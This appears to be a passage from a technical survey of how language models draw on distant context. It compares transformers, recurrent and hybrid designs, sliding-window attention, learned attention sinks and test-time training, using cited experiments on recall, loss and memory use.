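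The models without attention in that study are now old. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) compared a transformer with a modern recurrent model, each with 1 billion parameters. Late in training, their average losses were about the same, but the recurrent model was still 0.10 to 0.20 nats worse on tokens that completed a repeated sequence of five tokens. It made up for this by better predicting nouns, verbs and similar words that did not complete a repeated sequence.

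So the weakness that *Zoology* identified persists, but it no longer shows up in the average. Li and Merrill found something similar when they compared the transformer Olmo 3 7B with a hybrid version that has both recurrent and attention layers. The hybrid was better by 0.038 nats on content words, but its advantage almost vanished on long repeated sequences. The transformer was better at closing brackets opened earlier in the text, at every distance they tried.

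### Why copying is hard without attention

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, showed mathematically how a transformer can copy a long string. It takes the last n tokens it has written, finds the same n tokens in the original and writes the token that followed them there. This is an induction head that matches several tokens instead of one. It can go wrong only if the same n tokens occur twice in the original. For a random string of L tokens from an alphabet of D symbols, the probability of that is less than

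L² / D^n

With 300 random letters and n = 5, it is under 1 percent. A two-layer transformer can do this, and its vectors need to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length.

A model with a fixed-size state can reliably copy a random string only if the state can store it, which takes L·log₂ D bits for a string of L symbols drawn from D possibilities. A string of 300 letters needs only about 1,400 bits. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so limited storage can't fully explain failures on short strings.

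Learning to copy was the larger obstacle. Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, a state space model, to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. After training on strings of at most 50 letters, the best transformer copied strings of 1,000 almost perfectly, while Mamba failed soon after 50. Duplicate sequences planted in the strings made little difference to the transformer's accuracy when they were up to four tokens long, but longer ones lowered it, as one would expect if the transformer copied by matching about five tokens at a time.

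They found the same weakness in models trained on ordinary text. They gave each model a list of names and telephone numbers and asked for one of the numbers. With 70 or more entries, a Pythia transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Mamba models generally have slightly lower perplexity than Pythia models of the same size, so average loss was a poor guide to which model could look up a number.

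Not every attention-free model fails at this kind of recall. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) finds that Mamba came close to solving a simple recall task by using the short convolutions in its layers, not its recurrent state.

### What each kind of distant text contributes

Names and repeated phrases are the best-understood case. In *Zoology*, attention's advantage was largest for token pairs that were rare in the training data. Hu and colleagues likewise found that predictions of rare tokens tended to change more when the context grew, as long as the number of repeated sequences stayed the same.

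Few tokens depend this strongly on text from very far back. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) applies the LongPPL rule to 10,000 government reports, nearly all of them 32,768 tokens long. In these reports, 1.42 percent of tokens were easy for Llama 3.1 8B to predict with the full text but much harder with only the last 4,096 tokens. The full text lowered the loss on each of these tokens by more than 2 nats, and together these reductions lowered the average loss over all tokens by at least 0.028 nats. Each report had between 6 and 7,127 such tokens.

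The useful information in earlier text can also be concentrated in a few tokens. In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025), a model given the last 64 tokens and a handful of earlier ones predicted nearly as well as one given all 128. These distances are short, but the result is consistent with a mechanism that looks up a few places in the text and ignores the rest.

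Topic and style appear to account for less than half of the benefit of distant text. When O'Connor and Andreas replaced the distant text with an earlier passage from the same source, the model kept 45 percent of the benefit in the mid-range condition and 31 percent in the long-range one. Topic alone may contribute even less, since the replacement probably shared some names with the original. These results suggest that a general description of a document mostly could not replace its distant text, although the experiment did not test this directly. It also covered only about 1,000 tokens and used a small model, and topic might account for more of the slow improvement over many thousands of tokens.

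For definitions and instructions, the meaning usually matters more than the exact wording. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models use separate attention heads to copy wording and meaning. Token-copying heads attend to the next token to be repeated, while concept-copying heads attend to the end of a multi-token word, where the model tends to store the word's meaning.

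With its main token-copying heads switched off, Llama 2 7B could no longer copy lists of random tokens but could still translate lists of words. With its main concept-copying heads switched off instead, it had trouble with translations and synonyms but could still copy random tokens. It could still copy English words in either case, since both groups of heads can do that. Llama 3 8B, asked to copy a short Python loop with its token-copying heads switched off, wrote a one-line version that does the same thing. The results were similar for OLMo 2 and less clear for Pythia.

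A model may fail to apply a definition even when it can look back at it. Li and Merrill gave two entities different attributes, added 32 to 1,024 tokens of filler, and asked which entity had one of the attributes. The hybrid model, which combines attention with recurrent layers, stayed above chance at every distance. The transformer did worse than chance at some intermediate distances, although the answer was still in its context. Since both models had attention, the recurrent layers probably helped the hybrid keep track of which attribute belonged to which entity.

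The position of an instruction also matters. In another test by Jelassi and colleagues, a model received a few tokens as a search key and had to return the tokens that followed them in a longer string. When the key came after the string, models with a fixed-size state did badly on strings longer than those in training. When the key came first, their results were perfect, because they could search for it while processing the string and discard the rest. A model with a small memory may therefore handle a long document much better if the question comes before it.

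Language models seem to rely mainly on function-vector heads to follow worked examples in a prompt, such as three countries with their capitals before a fourth country. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave a model examples with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average from correct examples, and measured how far this restored the right answer. Most of the heads that helped most are not induction heads.

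In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads hurt accuracy on such tasks no more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads hurt it badly. Earlier studies had credited induction heads with this ability, partly because some heads are of both types. Some function-vector heads also began as induction heads during training, which led Yin and Steinhardt to speculate that learning to copy helps models learn the more abstract skill.

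The experiment by Şahin and colleagues suggests that a model can largely do without this step. On 34 tasks whose answers have to come from the model's own knowledge, the model trained without repeated pairs scored 19.5 percent and the ordinary model scored 20.6 percent. When none of the examples shared the correct answer, the altered model scored higher, 22.1 percent to 15.1, apparently because the ordinary model had been copying some of its answers from the examples. Most of these results come from a single training run of each model, and the altered model still formed some weak induction heads.

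A model's average loss falls as it gets more context. This drop depends more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, so it may be a poor measure of how well the model learns from examples in a prompt.

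## Models that mix short attention windows with full attention

A transformer that copies a name from 10,000 tokens back needs attention that extends that far, but perhaps not in every layer. Many recent models therefore use a short sliding window in most layers and full attention in only a few. The success of these models means that most layers don't need direct access to distant text, but not that nearby text is enough for prediction, since a single full-attention layer can look up any earlier token.

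Released models differ a lot in window size. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *RATTENTION*, describe the 4,096-token windows of Google's Gemma 2 as conservative, since the model trained on inputs of 8,192 tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have windows of only 128 tokens, as Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) note in *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*. MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, also has 128-token windows. According to *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), 39 of the model's 48 layers have these windows and the other nine have full attention. The model found facts hidden in texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens nearly 100 percent of the time.

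### How much memory the pattern saves

For every token, a full-attention layer in MiMo-V2-Flash stores four keys of 192 numbers and four values of 128, or 1,280 numbers in total. A sliding-window layer stores eight of each, or 2,560 numbers, but only for the last 128 tokens. If each number takes two bytes, the cache for a text of n tokens takes

(9 × 1,280 × n + 39 × 2,560 × 128) × 2 bytes

The cache for the full-attention layers grows by 22.5 KiB per token, while the cache for the short-window layers stays at 24.4 MiB once the windows are full. The table compares the total with that of a hypothetical version with full attention in all 48 layers, each storing 1,280 numbers per token.

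| Tokens of text | MiMo-V2-Flash | Full attention in all layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 47 MiB | 120 MiB | 2.6 |
| 32,768 | 744 MiB | 3,840 MiB | 5.2 |
| 262,144 | 5,784 MiB | 30,720 MiB | 5.3 |

Beyond about 1,100 tokens, the nine full-attention layers use more memory than the other 39 together. For very long texts, the number of full-attention layers therefore affects memory use much more than the window size does. Windows of 4,096 tokens would enlarge the cache in the last row by only 13 percent.

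Window size matters more for shorter texts. Wang and colleagues give the example of a 12-billion-parameter model with sliding windows in three quarters of its layers. On a 4,096-token text, windows of 4,096 tokens save nothing, while windows of 1,024 tokens let those layers drop three quarters of their entries, which saves 56 percent of the model's total entries.

### Attention sinks

Very short windows can hurt a model by cutting off its attention sinks, the first few tokens of an input, where trained transformers put attention weight that isn't needed elsewhere. Once a sliding window has moved past these tokens, the spare weight has to go to recent tokens, whose content may interfere. This harm has little to do with losing the information in the earlier text.

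The gpt-oss models and MiMo-V2-Flash avoid this with a learned number s for each head, which enters the softmax as an extra score:

weight of token j = exp(score_j) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(score_i)), summed over all tokens i in view

The weights now add up to less than 1, as if the rest had gone to an empty token. For example, if all 128 tokens in a window have a score of 0 and s is 8, the tokens together receive 4 percent of the weight, so the head contributes almost nothing. If one token's score rises to 10, their combined share rises to 88 percent.

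Xiaomi's researchers tested learned sinks in models with 32 billion parameters. They trained each model on 250 billion tokens, then on another 40 billion tokens in inputs of 32,768 tokens each. The first three rows of the table show results from before the training on long inputs.

| Test | Full attention | 128-token windows, no learned sinks | 128-token windows, learned sinks | 512-token windows, learned sinks |
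|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.3 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 54.7 | 52.4 | 56.1 | 54.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.2 | 36.9 | 36.9 | 37.9 |
| RULER (synthetic tasks, 32,000 tokens) | 89.4 | not given | 89.4 | 84.7 |
| NoLiMa (facts worded differently from the question) | 49.7 | not given | 51.2 | 38.5 |
| MRCR (finding passages in long conversations) | 32.5 | not given | 34.4 | 19.6 |

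With learned sinks, the model with 128-token windows matched or beat the full-attention model on all six tests. Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers caution that the results may depend on their model size, data and training. The poor long-text scores with 512-token windows are harder to dismiss, and other researchers have since found a similar pattern.

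The lack of learned sinks also helps to explain why a model with short windows did much worse than full attention in one study. In *Sliding Window Recurrences for Sequence Models*, Secrieru, Brixi and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, in inputs of 8,192 tokens. Full attention reached a perplexity of 10.95. A model that alternated full attention with plain 128-token windows reached 16.07, which is 0.38 nats worse. Adding sinks and a scaling adjustment to the same design lowered its perplexity to 10.90, slightly better than full attention.

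Missing text can't plausibly account for 0.38 nats. Half of the layers could still attend to the whole input, and the curves for OLMo 2 on web pages suggest that everything more than 100 tokens back improves prediction by only about 0.2 nats per token. More likely, the plain windows interfered with training or with the attention computation. Secrieru and colleagues changed the sinks and the scaling together, so their experiment doesn't show which was responsible. Xiaomi's model without learned sinks did far less badly, so the size of the problem evidently depends on other details.

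### Which layers fetch distant text

In the most systematic comparison of these designs, Qiao and colleagues tested a full-attention transformer against six hybrids in which every second layer had full attention. The other layers had windows of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens in three of the hybrids, and a recurrent mechanism (Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet) in the other three. All seven designs used learned sinks wherever they used softmax attention. The researchers trained each design at four sizes, from 15 to 104 million parameters (not counting the vocabulary vectors), on 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter. The inputs were 16,000 tokens long.

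For each design, they fitted the results from the three smaller sizes with a formula like Hoffmann and colleagues', but without the constant term. They checked the fits against the fourth size, then extrapolated to a model with 477 million parameters. The predicted validation-loss curves of all seven designs nearly coincided.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the validation texts were web pages that averaged 498 tokens, with a median of 269. A 512-token window covers most such pages completely, and a 2,048-token window covers nearly all of them. Only the model with 128-token windows regularly had to predict text when relevant words were outside the window.

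The researchers measured prediction on long texts with LongPPL, the perplexity on tokens that distant text helps to predict, using government reports that averaged about 13,300 tokens. After little training, the designs differed considerably, and the hybrid with 2,048-token windows did clearly worst. With more training, the gaps shrank and all the hybrids approached the full-attention model's performance. At the largest size, the researchers trained only the full-attention model and the hybrid with 128-token windows, so the convergence of the other designs at that size is a prediction.

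LongPPL can change much more than ordinary loss. For the smallest Gated DeltaNet hybrid, going from 100 to 1,000 training tokens per parameter lowered validation loss from 4.37 to 3.94 nats and LongPPL from 91 to 11. That drop in LongPPL is equivalent to 2.1 nats on the tokens it counts.

To find out which layers carried the distant information, Qiao and colleagues limited one kind of layer at a time to roughly the last 2,048 tokens. Limiting the full-attention layers raised LongPPL sharply in every hybrid, while limiting the other layers barely changed it. The second result is expected for the sliding-window models, whose windows were no longer than 2,048 tokens, but it is informative for the recurrent ones, because their states could in principle have carried information from the entire text. The learned sinks make it less likely that LongPPL rose merely because the limit hid the first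 few tokens.

A second experiment tracked a hidden fact through the layers. The researchers placed one of eight possible numbers in a 16,000-token text and ended the text with a question about it. After each layer, they used a simple classifier to predict the number from the last token's vector. Random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. These are the results for the middle layers of the hybrid with 128-token windows.

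| Layer | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | window | full | window | full | window | full | window | full |
| Classifier accuracy | 13% | 39% | 33% | 77% | 62% | 76% | 69% | 85% |

Accuracy rises at every full-attention layer and falls at every sliding-window layer. The falls don't prove that information disappears, because a layer could store it in a form that a simple classifier can't read. But the rises fit the other experiment well. In these models, the full-attention layers bring in the distant fact and the other layers mostly process what is already there.

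This division of labour suggests improving the full-attention layers directly. When Qiao and colleagues removed the position encoding from only those layers in a hybrid with 665 million total parameters, average accuracy on eight needle tasks rose from 66 to 82 percent. The full-attention transformer scored 67 percent. Scores on short tasks hardly changed, but accuracy fell from 35 to 0.5 percent on a task that requires finding the most frequent words in a long text. The change therefore helped with retrieval but not with every use of a long context.

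### Why a larger window can delay retrieval

A 2,048-token window works worse for long texts than a 128-token one, even though it gives the model strictly more text to work with. Qiao and colleagues call this effect "Large-Window Laziness" and explain it by what the full-attention layers have to learn. If a wide window already supplies nearly everything useful for predicting the next token, full attention adds little, and training does little to improve it. A narrow window leaves out more of the useful text, so training pushes the full-attention layers to find it.

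They tested this by tracking retrieval heads, attention heads that put much of their weight on a distant fact when the model has to return it. In the hybrid with 2,048-token windows, the main retrieval head received little effective training for about the first 1,500 steps, while other heads in the same model had no such delay. With smaller windows, the retrieval heads began to learn much earlier.

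In Llama 3.1 8B, a small change to the vector of a token 512 to 2,048 tokens back would still substantially affect the model's predictions. The effect levelled off at greater distances. A 2,048-token window would therefore cover most of the useful signal, while a 512-token window would leave much of it to full attention. The average doesn't show how many individual tokens depend on text from further away, but those tokens are rare, which is partly why full attention gets so little training on them.

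Cabannes and colleagues found the same effect in SWAX, a hybrid that has no full attention and alternates sliding windows with xLSTM layers, a type of recurrent layer. Among versions with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 150 billion tokens, the one with 128-token windows had the best average accuracy on needle tests, 16 percentage points above the one with 2,048-token windows. The models were trained on 16,000-token inputs, but on single-needle tests at 131,000 tokens, versions with short windows still succeeded about 30 percent of the time, while the version with 2,048-token windows almost never did.

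Another model used a window of either 128 or 2,048 tokens for each training batch, chosen at random with equal probability. For the last tenth of training and after training, it used only 2,048-token windows. On needle tests, it did about as well as the model with 128-token windows.

| Measure | Always 128 | Always 2,048 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on code | 2.551 | 2.523 | 2.502 |
| Average score on short tasks | 39.8 | 40.9 | 40.8 |
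| LongBench (mixed long-text tasks) | 10.7 | 11.1 | 11.8 |
| BABILong (reasoning over long texts) | 4.7 | 7.3 | 9.4 |

The random-window model had the same wide window at test time and still retrieved well, which is good evidence that a wide window harms retrieval through its effect on training. The results were similar with 7 billion parameters. Average loss did not reveal the problem. The always-2,048 model had a loss 0.011 nats lower than the always-128 model, although it was far worse at finding a needle.

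The always-2,048 model beat the always-128 model on both tests of realistic long-text tasks. When Cabannes and colleagues replaced the xLSTM layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, it also beat the random-window model. All these scores are low, as expected for a small model without further training for such tasks. The advantage of short windows is therefore best established for retrieving particular facts. In another set of 1.4-billion-parameter models, which combined sliding windows with full attention, larger windows again reduced needle accuracy at lengths of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

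### When sliding windows still have a cost

In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues reached less favourable conclusions with larger models. They trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, known as OlmPool, on the same data. They trained each model first on 140 billion tokens in inputs of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, then on 10 billion in inputs of 64,000. Some models had 4,096-token windows in three of every four layers, as the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 does. On the main measure, a collection of long-text tasks called HELMET, the models scored between 29.9 and 56.4 with inputs of 32,000 tokens.

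In paired comparisons, sliding windows lowered the HELMET score by 1 to 2 points on average. This may be little more than noise, because changing only the random starting weights changed long-context scores by an average of 7.7 percent of the range across all models, which would be about 2 points on HELMET.

Sliding windows lowered the score much more in models whose attention heads also shared keys and values, by about 9 points on average. In one pair of models with the same starting weights and otherwise identical designs, the score was 52.4 without sliding windows and 44.8 with them. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that each such feature limits what attention can express, and that a model can tolerate one limit more easily than several.

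Models with sliding windows did worse more consistently on LongPPL than on HELMET. Their LongPPL values were between 4.23 and 5.21, compared with 3.41 to 3.85 for models without sliding windows. So even the sliding-window models that did well on HELMET were worse at predicting the tokens that depend on distant text.

Training loss was again a weak predictor, accounting for only 29 percent of the variation in HELMET scores. The researchers also counted how many of four features each model had: sliding windows, shared keys and values, training inputs of only 4,096 tokens, and a normalization of queries and keys that tends to make attention less focused. This count accounted for 67 percent of the variation.

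OlmPool and the smaller experiments disagree less than they seem to, partly because they differed in the amount of training. The OlmPool models saw about 20 tokens per parameter before the switch to long inputs, while Qiao and colleagues used at least 100 and found that the gaps were largest early in training. OlmPool's windows were also much wider relative to the training inputs. In an input of 8,192 tokens, half of the positions have at most 4,096 tokens before them, so the window already covers everything that full attention could use at those positions. If wide windows delay retrieval, we should expect a long delay in the OlmPool models.

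Bertsch and colleagues checked whether differences between designs disappear with more training. They trained two designs, one similar to Olmo 3 and the other the worst in the pool, on up to 2 trillion tokens, and the gap between them remained. Both designs have sliding windows, so the test can't show whether the performance loss from the windows themselves shrinks. In a separate test, they extended the long-input phase to 50 billion tokens, and the worst design still scored lower than the Llama 3 design had after 1 billion. The Llama 3 design has full attention in every layer, but it also differs from the worst design in its normalization.

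Attention sinks may also be part of the explanation. The OlmPool models apparently had no learned sinks and had to use early tokens as sinks instead. Models that put more attention on the first 100 visible tokens tended to do better on long texts, and models with sliding windows put less attention there in their full-attention layers. This is only a correlation, and nobody has retrained the OlmPool designs with learned sinks to see whether sliding windows would still hurt performance on long texts.

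OlmPool neither supports nor refutes the explanation based on retrieval heads. Bertsch and colleagues found that the heads in all their models had very low retrieval scores, which differed little between designs. They suspect that the models were too weak for the measurement, or that something other than retrieval heads determines long-context ability so early in training.

The share of full-attention layers seems to matter little, at least in large models. When Qiao and colleagues reduced full attention from half of the layers to a quarter, the validation loss stayed the same. LongPPL was worse in the smallest models, where this would leave only two or three full-attention layers, but the gap closed as the models grew. In experiments by Secrieru and colleagues, the same reduction changed perplexity only from 10.90 to 10.91.

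### How small the window can be

The smallest workable window depends on what else the layer contains. The windows in Wang and colleagues' design, RATTENTION, come with a summary of all the older tokens. As each token leaves the window, the layer adds its key and value to a fixed-size matrix S:

S_t = S_(t−1) + φ(k_t)ᵀ · v_t

Here k_t and v_t are the key and value at position t, and φ transforms the keys so they can be stored this way. The layer computes ordinary attention over the last w tokens, reads the older ones from S_(t−w−1) with the current query, normalizes each result, and adds the two. Both parts use the same queries, keys and values, so the summary requires almost no extra parameters. One layer in four uses full attention.

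The researchers at Apple trained models with 12 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, in inputs of 4,096 tokens.

| Design | Average on nine short tasks | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 62.9 | 53.0 | 30.3 |
| Plain windows of 2,048 | 63.4 | 49.5 | 24.3 |
| Summary and windows of 512 | 63.4 | 51.5 | 29.6 |
| Summary and windows of 128 | 63.7 | 51.7 | 26.6 |
| Summary and windows of 32 | 62.8 | 49.7 | 26.6 |

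With the summary, even 32-token windows did about as well on these tasks as plain windows of 2,048 tokens. Wang and colleagues recommend 512-token windows, which also matched or slightly beat full attention when they trained on inputs of 8,192 tokens. The exact threshold is uncertain because scores don't rise steadily with window size. For example, models with 256-token windows scored 53.8 on MMLU, higher than those with 512-token windows.

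The summary helped most on texts longer than the training inputs. In models with 3 billion parameters, the version with 512-token windows scored 66 percent on RULER at 8,000 tokens, compared with 54 percent for 1,024-token windows. Full attention scored 3 percent and plain 2,048-token windows 7 percent. Again, a shorter window led to better long-range recall. The near-zero scores are little guide to how full attention performs in practice, though, because developers normally train a model on longer inputs before using it on them.

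Secrieru and colleagues replaced the windows with a simple recurrent layer called Phalanx. It processes text in blocks of 16 tokens, and each position receives information only from its own block and the one before, which limits it to at most 31 earlier tokens. When Phalanx layers alternated with full attention, perplexity was 10.85, slightly better than the 10.95 of the full-attention transformer, and training was 18 percent faster. With three Phalanx layers for every full-attention layer, perplexity was 11.01. When half of the layers have access to all the preceding text, the others apparently need only a sentence or two, at least for average loss. The researchers didn't test recall.

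It is less clear whether layers with a longer memory would work better alongside full attention than short windows do. In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026) found that combining full attention with Mamba worked better than combining it with sliding windows, even when the windows had sinks. Qiao and colleagues found hardly any difference in the end. But they had removed a short convolution from their Mamba layers and shrunk the state to keep the comparison simple, which may have put those layers at a disadvantage. Bae and colleagues also gave their 1-billion-parameter models equal computation instead of equal numbers of training tokens, so models whose layers needed less computation could train on more text.

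## Short windows backed by another form of memory

If every layer of a model has a short window, no layer stores all the earlier tokens, so the model has to keep any information from distant text in a smaller form. That form can be a recurrent state, a change to the model's weights, or notes the model has written. Some of these models match full attention on average loss, but most are still much worse at recalling a particular detail from beyond the window.

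### Learning from the text while reading it

Developers normally fix a model's weights when training ends. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) presents TTT-E2E, a method that keeps training the model on each document as the model reads it, so that the weights store the earlier text. Each new document starts from the original weights.

They introduce the idea with a toy transformer that has no attention layers. Its prediction depends only on the current token, so it can do no better than a table of which token tends to follow which. To give it a memory, they let it learn from every token it reads. The model predicts the token, compares the prediction with the actual token and takes one step of gradient descent:

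W_t = W_(t−1) − η·∇ℓ_t(W_(t−1))

Here W_t stands for the weights after t tokens, ℓ_t is the loss on token t, and η is the step size. The step changes the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss on that token. If "Dursley" has just followed "Mrs", the model will give "Dursley" a higher probability after the next "Mrs".

With ordinary starting weights, this helped the toy model only slightly. Ordinary training looks for weights that predict well if they never change, and such weights may be a poor starting point for further learning. TTT-E2E therefore trains the starting weights W_0 to give a low loss when the updates take place:

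L(W_0) = (1/T) · Σ ℓ_t(W_(t−1)), summed over the T tokens of a training text

This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. It takes more computation than ordinary training because the training program must compute how a change in W_0 would affect every later update. After this training, the toy model predicted texts of 128 tokens almost as well as a similar model with full attention.

Updating after every token would be slow and unstable in a large model, so the full design updates after about every 1,000 tokens. Between updates, a model without attention would again have only the current token as context, so the full design includes sliding-window attention with windows of 8,192 tokens. The updates change only the feed-forward networks in the last quarter of the layers. Each of those layers also has a second feed-forward network that stays fixed, to preserve what the model learned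 in training.

The amount of storage matters. In a 24-layer model with 760 million parameters, updating six or twelve layers let the loss keep pace with full attention as the context grew, but updating one or three did not.

The main experiment used models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 164 billion tokens. The researchers trained them first on web documents in inputs of 8,192 tokens, then on books in inputs of up to 128,000. TTT-E2E had a lower average loss than full attention at every length, by about the same margin. Models with only sliding windows fell further behind as the text got longer, as did models that combined the same windows with Mamba 2 or Gated DeltaNet layers. Beyond 32,000 tokens, the loss of these three rose with input length. Tandon and colleagues attribute the rise to noisier training, since each batch held fewer separate texts, and these models gained too little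 from the extra context to offset it.

On an Nvidia H100 chip, TTT-E2E processed a 128,000-token input 2.7 times as fast as full attention. But it was 3.4 times slower to train on 8,192-token inputs, the length used for most of its training.

### Where the lower loss comes from

Part of TTT-E2E's lead does not come from remembering distant text. On inputs of 8,192 tokens, the sliding window covers the whole input, so sliding-window attention is identical to full attention. Even at that length, the 760-million-parameter TTT-E2E model had a loss of 2.805 nats, compared with 2.827 for the ordinary transformer.

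The loss at each position supports the same conclusion. On long inputs, TTT-E2E had a lower loss than full attention at every position, but most of its advantage came from the earlier tokens, and the gap was small near the end. It was already ahead in the first 1,000 tokens, before its first update, when the two models differed only in their weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that this is because TTT-E2E's starting weights only have to suit the tokens before the first update, whereas an ordinary transformer's weights have to suit every position in the input. A similar specialization probably explains why Kaplan and colleagues' eight-token models had an advantage on early tokens.

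*Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the published curves for the first 8,000 tokens and found that the gap stayed roughly constant. If the updates helped the model learn more from its context than attention does, the gap should have grown. The paper also estimates that at 8,000 tokens the 3-billion-parameter model needs about 52 percent more memory per text than the transformer, because each text has its own copy of the changing weights. By the same figures, at 128,000 tokens full attention would need about 40 gibibytes and TTT-E2E less than 4.

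This reinterpreted old results, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. The original comparison with plain sliding windows is still good evidence that the updates preserve something useful, because both models lose direct access to text after 8,192 tokens but only the one without updates falls behind. The amount to make up is small, though, since Xiong and colleagues' model gained only about 0.035 nats on books from text more than roughly 5,000 tokens back.

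### Lower loss with almost no recall

Tandon and colleagues also ran needle tests on the 3-billion-parameter models. In the easiest one, the model has to return a passkey hidden in filler text. The last row of the table gives the share of the text that fits in an 8,192-token window.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
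| Full attention in one layer of six | 100% | 93% | 88% | 69% | 21% |
| Plain sliding windows | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| Mamba 2 and windows | 99% | 49% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| Gated DeltaNet and windows | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| TTT-E2E | 100% | 46% | 24% | 13% | 6% |
| Share of text inside the window | 100% | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |

TTT-E2E found randomly placed passkeys no more often than a model with no memory beyond its window would, which is about as often as the passkey fell inside the window. Apparently, neither the weight updates that lowered its average loss nor the recurrent layers of the other models preserved any of the passkeys. Stacking layers didn't help either, although 32 layers with these windows have a nominal reach of about 262,000 tokens.

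The test is difficult for this kind of memory because the passkey is unrelated to the surrounding text, and one mention among 1,000 tokens has little influence on an update computed from all of them. Tandon and colleagues describe the method as compression that leaves out seemingly irrelevant details. A character's name that recurs throughout a novel might be retained better.

A model can have the lower average loss and still fail this test because very few tokens in ordinary text require such recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) measured how few in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*. They trained five models of about 340 million parameters on educational web pages, one with full attention and four with linear attention, which stores keys and values in a fixed-size matrix. They picked out tokens that completed a rare pair already present in the input, much as Arora and colleagues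 had done. The table compares one of the four, Kimi Delta Attention, with full attention. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Tokens | Share of all tokens | Loss relative to full attention, nats | Effect on average loss, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a rare pair from 512 or more tokens back | 0.3% | +0.33 | +0.001 |
| Complete a rare pair from nearer | 1.4% | +0.07 | +0.001 |
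| All others | 98.3% | −0.02 | −0.020 |

This model's average loss is about 0.018 nats lower than that of full attention, although it is clearly worse at recalling rare pairs from far back. Removing that weakness would lower its average loss by only 0.001 nats. The other three models were also 0.14 to 0.22 nats worse on the rare pairs, but no more than 0.04 nats worse on everything else.

Failing to recall passkeys raises the loss even less, because books contain almost nothing like them. The result could be different for documents that refer back more often. In the government reports described earlier, text more than 4,096 tokens back lowered the loss by at least 0.028 nats per token. Losing all that information would erase a lead of about 0.02 nats. TTT-E2E has a wider window and might retain some of it, but Tandon and colleagues measured loss only on web pages and books.

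Average loss is therefore a fair measure of how well a model predicts typical text, but it can't show that the model has retained information from earlier text. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), which compares related designs with 4,096-token windows, also notes that a model can lower its average loss without improving retrieval.

Ordinary question-answering tests can hide the difference too. Lindqvist and Orvieto changed the answers in some documents, so that the models couldn't rely on facts from training, and asked trivia questions about the documents. The model with full attention gave the changed answer 16 percent of the time, and the model with Kimi Delta Attention gave it 14 percent of the time. When the prompt instead ended with the four words that came just before the answer in the document, the scores were 74 and 60 percent. The models had scored about the same on the trivia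 questions partly because both were bad at using the document.

### Attempts to close the recall gap

Lack of space is not the main reason these models forget. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single linear-attention layer only to recall pairs, with a state no larger than that of one layer in their language models. It recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a 16,000-token input. The number of pairs a layer could recall grew roughly in proportion to its state size and depended much less on the number of parameters.

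Ordinary training doesn't teach the models to use this capacity. When a 2,048-token passage was repeated, the full-attention model correctly predicted 95 percent of the tokens in the second copy. DeltaNet, another linear-attention model, predicted 56 percent. With a 4,096-token passage, DeltaNet was barely more accurate than it would have been without the first copy. Training it to copy raised its accuracy at that length to 99.8 percent but lowered its accuracy on new text from 49 to 22 percent.

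*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) reports a similar result for a small two-layer model. Under ordinary training, the model answered 2 percent of recall questions correctly, no better than chance. When training varied the distance between the facts and the question, the same architecture answered all of them correctly.

Lindqvist and Orvieto then tried a milder treatment during the last fifth of language training. They repeated some sentences later in the same input and used a variant of Fang and colleagues' method to give more weight to tokens that were easier to predict with a long context. The model then matched the ordinary full-attention model on rare pairs from far back, and its accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points. But perplexity on two standard tests also rose, by an average of 2.0, so a developer choosing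 between the two versions by average loss would pick the one with poorer recall.

Recall also depends on how much information the detail contains. In *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026), a Gated DeltaNet model with 340 million parameters had to retrieve an item hidden in about 1,000 tokens. It returned a word 99.6 percent of the time, a seven-digit number 38.4 percent and a 128-bit identifier 0.4 percent. Full attention scored at least 93 percent on all three. The earlier tests of Mistral 7B showed a similar difference between picking an answer and writing out a number. A passkey test with short answers may therefore overestimate how much a model remembers.

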